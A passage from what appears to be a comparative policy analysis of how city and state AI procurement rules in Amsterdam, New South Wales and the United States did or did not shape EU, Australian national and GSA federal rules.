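Party change explains why the American federal rules did not last, since a new president replaced the 2024 memoranda within months, but it does not explain where they came from. Before 2025, a Democratic administration based its rules on federal sources even though it shared many goals with California and Connecticut. In Australia, Labor replaced the conservative coalition nationally in 2022 and in New South Wales in 2023. Both changes came between the state framework and the national one, and the idea survived them. It may have been less partisan there, because no Australian party had campaigned against it as Republicans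 campaigned against Biden's order.

Legal tradition explains only part of the pattern. The EU has common procurement directives, so a buyer in another member country can use a clause written for a Dutch city with little legal adaptation. In the United States, federal and state purchasing run on separate codes, so GSA cannot copy a Californian term unchanged. But borrowing succeeded in Australia, which is also a federation with separate state purchasing rules and shares the American common-law tradition. Whether the higher-level rule is binding probably matters more. The EU and Australian documents are voluntary, so their drafters could borrow from anywhere, while GSA's clause binds contractors and needs federal authority.

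Shared drafters are the best explanation for why some local rules influenced higher-level ones. The same law firm worked for Amsterdam and on the European clauses, and ministers from New South Wales helped approve the national framework. In the United States, the ideas that can be shown to have entered the GSA clause came from a professor and a chip company that took part in the federal process. Timing also supports this explanation. Amsterdam and New South Wales had finished documents when a higher body began work, whereas most American states were writing their rules at the same time as OMB, often from its drafts.

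Three or four foreign cases cannot settle whether local rules influence national ones, especially since these cases are well known because something followed from them. Many other cities have published AI rules that no national government took up, including prominent examples such as Helsinki's register.

GSA may soon provide a better American test of state influence. To make its clause a permanent regulation, the agency still has to put it through formal rulemaking, with a public comment period. States and the GovAI Coalition could then submit specific wording, and GSA would normally have to respond to significant comments. If GSA changed the clause to match text that a state had proposed in a public comment, the evidence of influence would be as strong as it was for Tillipman's proposal in 2026.
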